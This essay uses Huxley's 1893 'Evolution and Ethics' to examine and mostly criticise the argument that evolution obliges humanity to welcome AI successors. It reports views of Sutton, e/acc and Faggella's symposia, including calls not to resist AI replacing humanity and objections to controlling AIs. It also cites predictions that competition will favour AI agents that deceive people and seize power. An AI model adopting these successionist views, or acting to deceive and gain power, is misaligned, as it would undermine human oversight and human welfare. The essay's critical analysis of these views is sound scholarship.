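# Huxley's "Evolution and Ethics" and the argument that evolution obliges us to welcome AI successors

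## Huxley, Spencer and the evolutionary optimism of the 1890s

"Evolution and Ethics" is a lecture that the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave at Oxford in 1893, after more than thirty years of publicly defending Charles Darwin's theory of evolution. In it he considered whether, if evolution has a direction, that gives us a reason to follow it. Many of his contemporaries thought it did. Huxley disagreed, and argued that moral progress depends on fighting the process that produced us. The question has returned because some AI researchers and writers now hold that AI is the next step in evolution and that people should therefore welcome it as their successor.

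### Natural selection and fitness

Darwin's theory explains how species change without anyone designing them. Huxley, in *Evolution and Ethics, and Other Essays* (1894), the volume that reprints the lecture, builds the theory from a few facts. Living things vary, and offspring inherit some of their parents' variations. Living things also produce more young than the available food and space can support, so many die before they breed. Some variations help individuals survive drought, frost, predators and rivals, and the individuals that have them leave more descendants. Over many generations, this process, called natural selection, changes the population. Darwin and Huxley called the competition behind it the struggle for existence. Nobody in 1894 knew what caused the variations, but the argument doesn't depend on their cause.

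The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" as another name for natural selection, and Darwin adopted it. The phrase has caused a lot of confusion. Fitness in biology is success in surviving and reproducing under the conditions at the time, and it implies nothing about moral worth. Huxley's example was the turf near his house on the Sussex downs, where the weeds and gorse were the fittest plants because they had outlasted their rivals in that soil and weather. In a different climate, other plants would have been the fittest.

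Selection also does not always make organisms more complex. The parasite *Lernaea* is limbless and wormlike, although it belongs to a group of active, many-limbed animals. Huxley had insisted since 1862 that any theory of evolution must allow for species that stay the same and species that become simpler. The phrase "survival of the fittest" made this easy to forget. *Jungle versus Garden*, a chapter of Clark University's online Huxley archive, quotes an 1890 letter in which he complained that the phrase had "done much harm" because many people took "fittest" to mean "best" or "highest".

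### Spencer's evolutionary ethics

Evolutionary ethics is any theory that draws conclusions about what is good or right from the facts of evolution, and Spencer's was the one Huxley knew best. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer set out to find a scientific basis for right and wrong. He thought this was urgent because moral rules were losing their religious authority, and he feared what would happen if the old rules disappeared before anyone had worked out new ones.

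Spencer began with conduct, which he defined as acts adjusted to ends. This definition excludes the purposeless movements of an epileptic fit but includes the behaviour of animals, which he thought improved from the lowest animals to the highest. A microscopic infusorian swims about at random and usually starves or is eaten within hours. A cuttlefish hunts, hides in a cloud of its own ink and anchors itself with its suckers. Spencer measured the improvement by the quantity of life, meaning its length multiplied by its breadth. An oyster may well outlive a cuttlefish, but it does far less in the same amount of time.

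So far this is natural history. The moral part comes in when Spencer asks what all this conduct is for. Animals act to keep themselves alive and to raise their young, and in both they mostly get in each other's way: a hawk feeds its brood by killing small birds. Spencer counted conduct of this kind as imperfectly evolved, since there was still room for a form of life in which one creature's success did not require another's failure. Conduct could reach its limit only in permanently peaceful societies, where each person lives fully without preventing anyone else from doing the same. It would rise higher still if people also helped one another. Spencer then looked at how people ordinarily use the words "good" and "bad", found that the usage matched his scale, and concluded that good conduct is the "relatively more evolved" conduct. (The philosopher G. E. Moore later attacked exactly this step.)

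This theory is very optimistic, though gentler than the phrase "survival of the fittest" suggests, because Spencer thought evolution would end in peace and mutual aid. He also saw that the theory assumes life is worth living, since otherwise making it longer and fuller would not be good, and he asked outright whether evolution had been a mistake. Someone who thinks life brings more misery than happiness ought to condemn conduct that prolongs it. But Spencer argued that pessimists and optimists apply the same test, because both judge life by whether its pleasures outweigh its pains. He explicitly concluded that pleasure was the final standard of good and bad conduct.

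Spencer's politics drew on the same model. According to *Jungle versus Garden*, he reasoned that because no government interferes with competition among animals, none should interfere with competition among people. If competition is already improving society, interference can only slow that improvement. In March 1875, The Spectator reported Spencer denouncing as "political fetichism" the expectation that government agencies would do good that private enterprise could not.

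Huxley opposed both this individualism and schemes to improve the human race by selective breeding. The two are easy to confuse because supporters of both appealed to evolution, but they required very different governments. Spencer wanted a government that did little beyond keeping the peace, while selective breeding needed one with the power to decide who may have children, much as a pigeon fancier decides which birds to mate.

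Huxley told the individualists that people owe something to the society that protects them, and he told the breeders that nobody was clever enough to do the choosing. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character could look at a hundred boys and girls under fourteen and pick out the ones who would make useful citizens. He also feared that people who got used to disposing of the weak would lose the sympathy that holds a society together. A reader could accept both objections to the breeders and still be an individualist of Spencer's kind. To answer both camps at once, Huxley had to challenge their shared belief that whatever improved plants and animals must also improve human society.

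### Huxley's path to the lecture

Huxley had once been much closer to the optimists. In 1860, after the death of his young son Noel, he wrote to the clergyman Charles Kingsley that the justice of the system of things was "as clear to me as any scientific fact". According to Goslee (2004), in *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*, Huxley at first saw evolution and social progress as converging but later found nature more and more remote from human welfare. This outline seems right, though the letters in *Jungle versus Garden* make the change look less tidy. Huxley was already writing in 1854 that pain is inevitable, and by 1876 he thought that any designer of the universe would be no more benevolent than malevolent.

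Huxley's public quarrel with Spencer began with *Administrative Nihilism*, an address of 1871. Parliament had recently passed an Education Act, and a minority objected that the state should act only as a policeman. Huxley answered that even a state limited to policing would have plenty to do. He argued that a neighbour whose foul drains expose others to typhoid restricts their freedom as surely as if he walked about with a pistol, and so does one who leaves his children unvaccinated.

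Huxley then turned to an essay in which Spencer had compared society to a living body, with Parliament as the brain. He pointed out that the brain does not leave the muscles and glands to follow their own interests. If the comparison showed what the state *ought* to be, as well as what it is and how it came about, it supported far more government than Huxley himself wanted. He declined to rely on this argument because, he said, people join a society on terms and keep an independent existence within it, unlike the cells of a body. The passage is a short part of a long speech about schools and drains, but in it Huxley distinguished how a thing came to be from how it ought to be, a distinction he needed again in 1893.

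Seventeen years later, in *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society* (1888), Huxley turned from the state to nature. He asked his readers to imagine a wolf hunting a deer. We admire a man who defends the innocent and despise one who helps a killer. But nature equips the wolf to catch the deer just as skilfully as it equips the deer to escape, so if we judge nature by the same standard, the praise and the blame cancel out. He concluded that nature is non-moral, meaning neither moral nor immoral.

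Some evolutionists offered the consolation that the perfection of the descendants would make up for the suffering of their ancestors. Huxley wondered what compensation *Eohippus*, the small early ancestor of the horse, gets from the fact that one of its descendants wins the Derby some millions of years later. Perfection might also never come. Physicists of the time believed that the Earth was steadily cooling. If so, Huxley wrote, evolution would one day mean adaptation to a universal winter, and only organisms as simple as the diatoms of the polar ice and the algae that colour red snow would survive. That decline would be as much a part of evolution as the rise before it. The physics is out of date, but this point does not depend on it.

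The essay is less consistent about human affairs. Huxley described civilisation as a long attempt to escape the struggle for existence, but he assumed that industrial nations were locked in one. Britain had 36 million people, was adding more than 300,000 a year, and could feed only about half of them from its own soil. It had to sell its manufactured goods or starve. He defended taxes for schools partly for this reason, as a kind of war tax. So he was still interpreting society through biology, although he had broken with Spencer. He predicted that the essay would put Spencer "in a white rage", and in 1890 Spencer replied in print with a charge of "ethical nihilism".

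### The lecture of 1893 and the Prolegomena of 1894

George Romanes, a younger biologist and a friend of Huxley's, had founded an annual lecture at Oxford and invited him to give it. William Gladstone, the Prime Minister, gave the first lecture in 1892, and Huxley gave the second on 18 May 1893 in the Sheldonian Theatre. Huxley wanted the occasion partly because the statistician Karl Pearson had listed him that January among the supporters of unlimited competition between individuals, which Huxley called a "grave misrepresentation".

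The terms of the lectureship barred religion and politics, which made it awkward to speak about ethics. Huxley got round this by spending much of the hour on ancient India and Greece. He described how Buddhists and Stoics had looked for moral sense in a changing universe full of pain, and he came to the "ethics of evolution" of his own day only towards the end.

Much of the audience could not hear Huxley. According to Oxford Magazine's *The Romanes Lecture*, he had just recovered from influenza, and cabs rattled over the cobbles outside throughout the lecture. The reviewer still admired it, and remarked that Oxford tutors had been trying for years to say the same thing to pupils caught up in a "fashionable craze" for drawing moral guidance from evolution. The printed text sold 3,000 copies in a month.

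Huxley still held that human beings, including their morals, are products of evolution, but some readers thought he had changed sides. The philosopher Andrew Seth noted that year, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, that the conclusion had the air of a recantation, coming from the pioneer of evolution. Huxley's critics, including Spencer, were puzzled by how a product of evolution could be opposed to evolution. In 1894 he added an introduction to the lecture, the Prolegomena, mainly to address that puzzle. It contains his best-known illustration, the garden that its gardener must defend against the surrounding wilderness.

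### Facts, duties and valid arguments

Philosophers distinguish *descriptive* statements, which are about how things are, were or will be, from *normative* statements, which are about what is good or what someone ought to do. "Weeds are spreading across the garden" is descriptive, and "you should pull them up" is normative. Predictions are descriptive, but they can contain normative words. "Evolution is leading to a higher form of life" is a prediction that contains the normative word "higher", and it helps to ask what that word means before agreeing with the prediction.

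An argument is *valid* when its premises, if true, guarantee its conclusion. The premises don't have to be true. "All fish live in trees, cod are fish, so cod live in trees" is valid.

Suppose a friend at a party tells you, "You'll miss the last bus unless you leave now, so you ought to leave now." This argument isn't valid as it stands, because you could agree about the bus and still stay if you planned to walk home or sleep on the sofa. It becomes valid if the friend adds, "and you ought to do whatever it takes to catch the last bus." A premise like this, which links a fact to a value, is a *bridge premise*. People usually leave it out because everyone present already accepts it, and this usually does no harm.

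Like the advice about the bus, the argument "Evolution is heading there, so we ought to go there" leaves out a premise. The premise is something like "we ought to go wherever evolution is heading", which is much harder to accept once stated. In 1888, Huxley expected evolution to lead eventually to simple organisms such as diatoms and the algae of red snow.

Spencer, to his credit, gave a reason for calling more evolved conduct good, which was that it brings more happiness than misery. But this reason weakens his position more than he seems to have noticed. If happiness is what makes the later stages of evolution good, they are not good simply because they come later, and a stage that brought more misery than happiness would be bad by Spencer's own test.

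## The argument that evolution obliges us to welcome AI successors

Spencer expected evolution to end in a peaceful human society. Many people who now look to evolution for guidance expect it to go beyond human beings, and some think this would be good. *AI successionism* is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Not all successionists argue from evolution, and they disagree about what should happen to people. The 2026 paper *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the view as gaining momentum, but adds that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction.

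The idea dates back to at least 1989. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a Truthdig essay by a critic of successionism, quotes an article from that year in which the roboticist Hans Moravec "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" and offers to help the process along.

### Richard Sutton

The most compact statement of the argument comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a reward. The abstract of Sutton's *The future of AI* (2026), a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 10 February, makes three points. The first is that future AI will learn from its own experience and not from human data. The second is that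 in the politics of AI, as in the politics of people, we should avoid centralised control and seek decentralised cooperation. The third is that one way to see AI is as the universe's "inevitable next big step", "in which case" we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

The words "in which case" mark the abstract's move from description and prediction to claims about what people ought to do. The abstract contains no reason for this move, but abstracts are short, and Sutton has said much more elsewhere.

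In June 2023, Sutton spoke at a conference in Toronto. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, denied that humans are the final beings, and argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He did not want this freedom for every system, and gave self-driving cars as an exception. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to talk of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, which he said had virtually never happened. Sutton agreed and said he wanted to avoid dominance.

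He was blunter that year in a Shanghai talk called *AI succession*. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), a paper on how opponents of AI replacement might unite, quotes him as saying that succession is inevitable and that "we should not resist it". In Singapore in June 2025, he predicted that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, according to the National University of Singapore's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

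Sutton was more careful three months later in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He gave four reasons why power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by AI. He then said that this could turn out well or badly, and asked how we should feel about it. He encouraged people to think positively, because humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and working out how intelligence operates would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad", which made him more open to change.

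Sutton's remaining reason was about the history of the universe, which he divided into four stages: dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed things. Animals and plants are replicators, which means they copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. A designer who understands intelligence can change the design, and an AI could design further AIs, until copying no longer produced anything interesting. Sutton said we should be proud of starting this transition.

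Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, so regarding AIs as part of humanity would not settle whether to hand power to them. He added that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change from a bad situation, and that a Russian of the time would have done well to ask what kind of change it would bring. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned them against feeling entitled to control it because they were here first. He called it "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as offspring or be horrified by them, and he wanted any change to be voluntary.

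The abstract has none of these large qualifications. He gave the talk five months after the interview appeared, so the abstract is hard to read as an early, cruder version of his view.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants to speed up technological progress, especially in AI. It started on Twitter, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its introduction to a May 2022 post by Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Beff Jezos and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, published one of the movement's founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July that year.

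The notes begin with thermodynamics. Under the right conditions, matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and convert it into entropy (roughly, energy too dispersed to use). According to Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the universe "favors" futures with more of this, meaning that such futures are more probable. They treat biological evolution as a special case, because things that replicate well use up more energy. Intelligence works on a shorter timescale, by spotting patterns that help an organism find resources. They also count capitalism as a form of intelligence, since it moves resources towards the companies and other groups most useful to civilisation.

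This theory describes what happens, but the pair turn it into advice by giving e/acc the goal of helping the process to accelerate. They write that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" (the quotation marks are theirs) and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They describe only "parts of e/acc", with Verdon as the example, as post-humanist and holding that intelligence must move into non-biological hardware to reach the stars.

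Supporters of e/acc have given different answers about whether the movement wants people to disappear. In an issue of its newsletter quoted by Truthdig, the answer to "Do you want to get rid of humans?" is a plain no, and the investor Garry Tan has said that e/acc means more humans as well as more AIs. But when someone asked Verdon in December 2022 whether the consciousness that e/acc hopes to preserve could be something other than human, he replied that it could. The Truthdig essay suggests that the friendlier statements may be marketing, but they may also reflect disagreement within a loose online movement.

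### The Worthy Successor symposia

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who does market research on AI, has brought people together in person to discuss succession. He defines a *worthy successor* as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. He believes that creating one should be the moral aim of advanced AI. The phrase is also the name of an interview series on his channel, The Trajectory. Sutton was the second guest, in *Richard Sutton* (2024), and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was the fourth. The guests do not necessarily share Faggella's opinions.

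Faggella held two symposia in 2025. At the first, about 100 AI researchers, philosophers and technologists heard talks in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. WIRED reported on the event, and the Center for Genetics and Society carries the opening of that report. Faggella had told the WIRED reporter that the event was about "posthuman transition" and not about AI that serves forever as a tool.

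The second was an invitation-only meeting at the New York Academy of Sciences in September. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described the meeting in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Because of the condition, readers can't tell who they were or what most of them believe.

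One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, rejected the whole idea and said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that may be the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further than people can and have experiences better than any we can imagine.

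The audience applauded loudly, but people expressed different views over drinks afterwards. According to Vox, a biologist wanted a select group of humans to merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, reasoning that AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Others were transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings with technology and preserve some version of humanity. Several of these people would not have called themselves successionists.

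### The trend argument

Sutton's abstract and the e/acc notes have a pattern of reasoning in common, though neither sets it out in full. With the missing steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Evolution tends towards more of X.
2. AI is the next step in X.
3. What evolution tends towards ought to be furthered.
4. So we ought to welcome AI successors.

This is the *trend argument*. Speakers differ on X, which is whatever they think is increasing. Truthdig quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber on a scheme that leads the universe "from lower complexity towards higher complexity". Sutton emphasizes the change from copying to design, while Jezos and bayeslord emphasize the capture of energy, along with the intelligence that helps to capture it.

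Energy use and consciousness need not increase together. A machine could use a vast amount of energy without being conscious of anything, so the trend could continue after consciousness had disappeared. Jezos and bayeslord answer that "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage against conscious ones. They offer no evidence for this, and unless that claim is true, nothing guarantees that they would like the future they expect.

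The word "evolution" in premise 1 also covers more than Darwin's theory does. Clouds of dust do not have offspring that inherit their variations, so natural selection can't explain how they become stars. Sutton's abstract has "development" here, while the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), a report of a speech he gave that September, has "evolution". Either word is fine, as long as nobody treats the evidence for natural selection as evidence for a trend from dust to AI.

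Premise 2 is too weak to support the conclusion as it stands. Carson could agree that AI is the next step in intelligence and still want it to remain a tool, because intelligence can increase without people handing over the world. The conclusion follows only if premise 2 means that the next step is AI *taking over from* humanity. Sutton believes this, since he expects the most intelligent things to gain power over time, but he needs a separate argument for it.

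Premise 3 is the bridge premise, which connects the facts to a duty. Proponents of the trend argument seldom state it, and it can be read in at least four ways.

### Four readings of premise 3

One way to test the argument is to ask what its supporters would say if the trend ran the other way, towards the diatoms and red-snow algae that Huxley expected on a cooling Earth.

On the *definitional* reading, "good" simply means "further along the trend", so premise 3 is true by definition. Anyone who accepts this reading has to call the algae an improvement on us. Spencer came close to it when he equated good conduct with more evolved conduct, but his final standard was pleasure. Among recent writers, Jezos and bayeslord come closest with the "will of the universe", but only if acting well means nothing more than following that will, which they never say. They also praise the future they expect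 for its larger civilisations and its consciousness, which suggests they have some other standard in mind. Sutton's "in which case" could rest on a definition, but *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes him as saying that the development of superhuman AI will be "beyond good and bad", and something beyond good can hardly be good by definition. Answering this reading requires examining what the word "good" means.

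A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* asked what you would think of a doctor who declined to treat your mother's cancer because the universe willed that her nutrients return to the soil. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks natural processes are right simply because they are natural. It is weaker against someone who thinks this particular process usually has good results.

That person holds the *evidential* reading, on which the trend is a sign of what is good but doesn't make it good, just as a queue outside a restaurant is a sign of good food but doesn't improve it. Someone who reads premise 3 this way can say that the sign has stopped being reliable in the case of the algae. Much of the e/acc text fits this reading. Beff Jezos and bayeslord have "faith" in adaptation because, they argue, regulators work with models far too simple for a complicated society, while competition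 among many variants finds out what is useful. They add that if every species among our ancestors had feared being succeeded, our own intelligence and civilisation would never have emerged. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, apparently holds a similar view. According to Truthdig, he thinks that digital life is the "natural and desirable" next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if we let digital minds be free.

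The evidential reading treats evolution as a sign of what is good, so the answer to it depends on how reliable that sign has been. Evolution's record looks good to us partly because we are among the survivors and not among the species that died out. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives a more direct reply, which is that unrestrained evolution would not be good even for the AIs, since they might suffer from the competition as other forms of life do. If so, someone who cares about our successors has a reason to restrain the process that is supposed to produce them.

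On the *inevitability* reading, nobody can stop the trend, so we should go along with it. By the same reasoning, we should go along with the algae too. "Inevitable" is the word Sutton returns to most often, in 2023, 2025 and 2026. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* lists his remark that succession is inevitable as an example of defeatism, and his remark that we should embrace it as an example of collaborationism, the belief that one will gain from the other side's victory. The labels are hostile, but the paper is right to separate the two remarks. If succession can't be prevented, that is a reason not to waste effort on preventing it, but not a reason to be proud of it. We could still prepare for it, as people mend their roofs before winter.

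The claim that succession is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with other things its defenders want. Sutton hopes that change will be voluntary, but it is hard to see how succession could be voluntary for people who don't want it and can't stop it. Supporters of e/acc want to help along a process that the universe supposedly favours already. Their help might make AI successors arrive sooner, but the trend alone can't show that sooner is better. A reply to this reading therefore has to address both whether succession can be stopped and what would follow if it couldn't.

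Finally, someone may think that X is valuable for reasons that have nothing to do with evolution. On this *independent-value* reading, the trend is good only because it leads to X, and we ought to fight it if it began to favour algae instead. Faggella's torch fits this reading. He values the flame because of what consciousness is, and he would presumably want to protect it even if the universe were putting it out. Verdon may think something similar, though the evidence is second-hand. A commenter in a discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports him as saying that a world with less consciousness would have less value. Sutton's pride in a scientific achievement and his objection to enslaving AIs don't depend on a cosmic trend either.

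Read this way, the argument rests on the premises that consciousness, knowledge, or something else is valuable and that AI successors would bring more of it. It no longer needs its claims about evolution, so proving that evolution is no guide to ethics would not refute it. Critics would have to ask whether AIs would have the valuable thing, and whether having more of it would justify replacing the people who have it now.

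Sutton's abstract is the hardest of these texts to classify. "Inevitable" suggests the inevitability reading. "Next big step" implies progress, which suggests that the direction of the universe either defines what is good or is evidence of it. "Pride" makes most sense if AI is worth creating for its own sake. He probably means several of these at once, as people often do in conference talks. But they are different claims, and a critic who refutes one still has to answer the others.

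## Huxley's two objections to an ethics drawn from evolution

Near the end of the Oxford lecture, on pages 79 to 81 of the *Collected Essays* edition, Huxley asks how far the theory of evolution can assist in "the great work of helping one another". He takes for granted that people can make life better or worse, and that anyone able to make it better has a duty to try. He doesn't derive this duty from biology, and he makes two objections to the writers who thought biology could add to it, one about where moral feelings came from and the other about the word "fittest".

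### The thief and the philanthropist

Huxley thought the "ethics of evolution" would usually be better called the "evolution of ethics", because much of what its proponents offered was evidence that moral feelings had evolved. He had little doubt that they were on the right track. But he pointed out that immoral feelings had evolved too, and that the thief and the murderer "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". An evolutionary origin therefore supports moral feelings no more than immoral ones.

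A feeling can't deserve to be obeyed just because it evolved. Sympathy evolved, but so did greed and cruelty. If having evolved were enough, we would have to obey all three, which is impossible when greed or cruelty conflicts with sympathy.

This assumes that greed and cruelty did evolve. Huxley thought that people inherit an insatiable hunger for enjoyment from a long line of ancestors who won the struggle for existence by asserting themselves. Biologists now have more specific examples. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites chimpanzees that attack other communities and lions that kill cubs as behaviour that natural selection favoured because it spread the animals' own genes.

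Spencer could have answered that he approved only of the *more* evolved kinds of conduct, and that he would have ranked the thief's conduct low. Successionists can give a similar answer, since Sutton can be proud of AI without admiring murderers. So this objection defeats the idea that whatever is natural is good, but it doesn't apply to the idea that the later stages of evolution are better than the earlier ones.

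Huxley also compared ethics to beauty. He expected scientists to explain one day how the sense of beauty evolved, but he thought the explanation would neither strengthen nor weaken anyone's intuition that one thing is beautiful and another ugly. For example, if people enjoy green valleys because their ancestors found water in them, learning this would help them understand their pleasure but wouldn't make the valleys look any more or less beautiful.

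The comparison oversimplifies slightly, because learning where a belief came from sometimes should change how much you trust it. If you discover that you distrust a colleague only because he looks like a boy who bullied you at school, you should trust him a bit more. If a fisherman's hunch about a storm comes from forty years of watching the sky, you should probably stay ashore. How much to trust a belief depends on whether its source is reliable on that subject. Natural selection kept the feelings that helped our ancestors leave descendants. It is a reliable source of moral feelings only to the extent that what helps people leave descendants is also right, and Huxley's other objection gives reasons to doubt that it usually is.

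### "Fittest" and "best"

The writers Huxley was criticising had noticed that animals and plants have, on the whole, become better organised through the struggle for existence, and concluded that people in society should rely on the same struggle to improve them. Huxley accepted the observation but rejected the conclusion. He blamed the mistake on the phrase "survival of the fittest", as he had in his letter of 1890, because "fittest" suggests "best", which has a moral flavour. In the full letter, in *Letters and Diary 1890*, he also wrote that he saw no trace of moral purpose in nature, and called such purpose an article of "exclusively human manufacture".

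In the lecture, Huxley returned to the example of a cooling climate. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest plants might be only lichens, diatoms and the organisms of red snow. If it grew hotter, the valleys of the Thames and the Isis (the Thames at Oxford, where he was speaking) might support only the creatures of a tropical jungle. In either case, the survivors would be the fittest in the same sense that oaks and deer are now.

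Huxley had been using this example for almost thirty years. In *Criticisms on "The Origin of Species"* (1864), he replied to the anatomist Albert Kölliker, who thought Darwin's theory required organisms to need perfecting. Huxley answered that the theory did not require this, which he considered a merit. In a polar climate, he wrote, crustaceans would have the advantage over insects, and seals and whales over primates. He compared organisms under the older theory of design to rifle bullets, each fired at a mark, and organisms under Darwin's theory to grapeshot, a spray of small balls of which one hits something and the rest miss.

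The cold-climate case is a good thought experiment because it changes only the climate. Living things still vary, inherit traits and produce more young than can survive, but now lichens survive instead of oaks. Huxley still called the lichens "humbler", and he can't have got that ranking from selection, which in this case favours the lichens.

But the case proves only that selection *can* favour the worse of two things, not how often it does. Nine days after the lecture, The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* accepted the example and remained favourable to evolution. A successionist can do the same, arguing that the world isn't turning into a snowfield and that selection favours intelligence under present conditions.

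### Two growing lineages

A bit of arithmetic separates winning from being better in any climate. Suppose a population has 100 members, of which one belongs to lineage A and 99 to lineage B. A grows by 10% a generation and B by 5%. After *n* generations the ratio of A to B is

(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)^*n*

A overtakes B when this ratio passes 1, which happens when *n* is greater than ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.05), or about 98.8. After 99 generations, A has roughly 12,500 members and B has roughly 12,400. After another 99, A makes up about 99% of the total.

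A is the fitter lineage, and anyone can work that out without knowing whether its members are kind, cruel or conscious. A's members might nurse one another through illness while B's live by raiding, or the reverse. A would still be fitter if it were software that copies itself and feels nothing, and B were the human race.

This is awkward for the evidential reading of the trend argument, on which evolution's direction is a sign of what is good. A's victory is evidence that A is good only if good lineages are more likely to win than bad ones. If kindness and cruelty are equally likely to produce 10% growth, A's victory isn't evidence either way, and if cruelty is more likely to produce it, the victory is evidence against A. Anyone defending the evidential reading therefore needs some reason to believe that selection tends to favour what we value.

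### When selection favours what we value

Huxley accepted that natural selection sometimes favors cooperation. In the Prolegomena, he argued that early families that stayed together longer had an advantage over others because they had more members to defend them. Other things being equal, the tribe with the best order at home and the most loyal support abroad would survive. In an 1890 letter, he suggested that state socialism, which he disliked, might be a product of natural selection, since bees and ants carry it to perfection.

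The American philosopher John Dewey (1898), in an article also called *Evolution and Ethics*, took this much further. He imagined an early group at war, debating whether to kill its sick and aged members to save food. The leader tells them not to, saying that looking after helpless people will teach the group to plan ahead and will bind its members together so closely that no rival without such habits can withstand them.

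Dewey also replied to the cold-climate case. Huxley had contrasted the people fittest under "the whole of the conditions" with those who are ethically best. Dewey answered that the whole of the conditions now includes society, with its habits, demands and ideals. A decent society makes decent people fit, much as cold makes lichens fit, and the unfit person is, in practice, the antisocial one. On this view, the fittest people are also the ethically best, provided that we count all the conditions.

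Dewey was right that Huxley couldn't say fitness depends on the weather and ignore how it depends on society. But Dewey's reply works only where the society is decent. In a slave-owning society, the habits, demands and ideals include slavery, and a person who hides fugitives is badly adapted to them. Dewey did say that fitness includes being ready for change, so he could call that person fit for a freer future society. But societies also change for the worse, and someone who adapts early to a coming tyranny is fit in the same sense.

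Cooperation has a limit too, because Huxley's tribes and Dewey's leader value it for helping them beat outsiders. Selection of this kind gives nobody a reason to be kind to those outsiders. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species. If AIs succeeded us, people would be the other species. The paper predicts that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a related pressure, "survival of the most addictive", in which products that people can't put down spread whether or not they benefit their users.

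Selection therefore favours a trait we value when it helps its owners to multiply and their rivals have no easier way to get the same benefit. Kindness has often met these conditions among people who depend on one another. Whether it would meet them among AIs, or between AIs and people, depends on how they live and compete.

### Bostrom's uninhabited society

Huxley's example of lichens doesn't count against trusting evolution only while it produces greater intelligence, because lichens are simple. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers that harder case, describing futures in which complexity and intelligence keep increasing but everything we care about disappears.

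In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people learn to copy their minds onto computers, and the copies compete for work. A copy that needs arithmetic finds it cheaper to rent a specialised module than to keep the skill itself. Then it rents a language module, and later a module that makes its personal decisions. Over time, the more efficient copies outcompete those that prefer to do things for themselves. Eventually the economy may consist of modules and vast combinations of them, cleverer than anything alive today, with no conscious being among them. Bostrom called this "an uninhabited society" and thought it would be a catastrophe because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He did not object to machines as such, since he thought it made no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon.

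In the other future, the workers are still conscious, but they do nothing except work. Humour, love, games, music and friendship were useful to our ancestors, or at least didn't hold them back. Bostrom saw no good reason to be confident that they will stay useful. The fittest worker might be one that works without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of economic output.

A peacock's tail impresses peahens because only a healthy peacock can carry it, and human wit and dancing may have begun as similar displays. Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that fun would survive as a form of display. Much of this display is connected with sexual selection, and minds that copy themselves may have no use for sex. They might also prove their qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them, as banks now judge a customer by his statements more than his watch. And some displays,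 such as the macho posturing that leads to gang violence, aren't worth having.

Bostrom pointed out that even if only a few people chose this life, agents who care only about multiplying would spread, as lineage A does from its 1%. The agents who still enjoyed themselves might never die out, and might even grow in number, as B grows about 125-fold before A overtakes it. Bostrom still counted that as a disaster, because the others would have used up space, matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives. He also argued that the winners wouldn't deserve the world just because they were fitter. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that a good result.

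Bostrom did not predict either future. He allowed that the most efficient arrangement might be a mind much like ours, in which case outsourcing would stop early. If Jezos and bayeslord are right that unconscious intelligences would be at a disadvantage, Bostrom's first future won't happen. But he thought we have no strong reason to assume either that competition will lead to such futures or that it won't. That uncertainty weakens the evidential reading, because competitive success is poor evidence of value if competition could also lead to futures like these.

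His remedy is more debatable. He concluded that if competition does lead there by default, only a single power at the top of the world order could prevent it, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy life. He listed a world dictatorship as one possible form of this power, which will put many readers off. A reader can reject the remedy and still accept his doubts about where competition leads.

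### What evolution's record is worth

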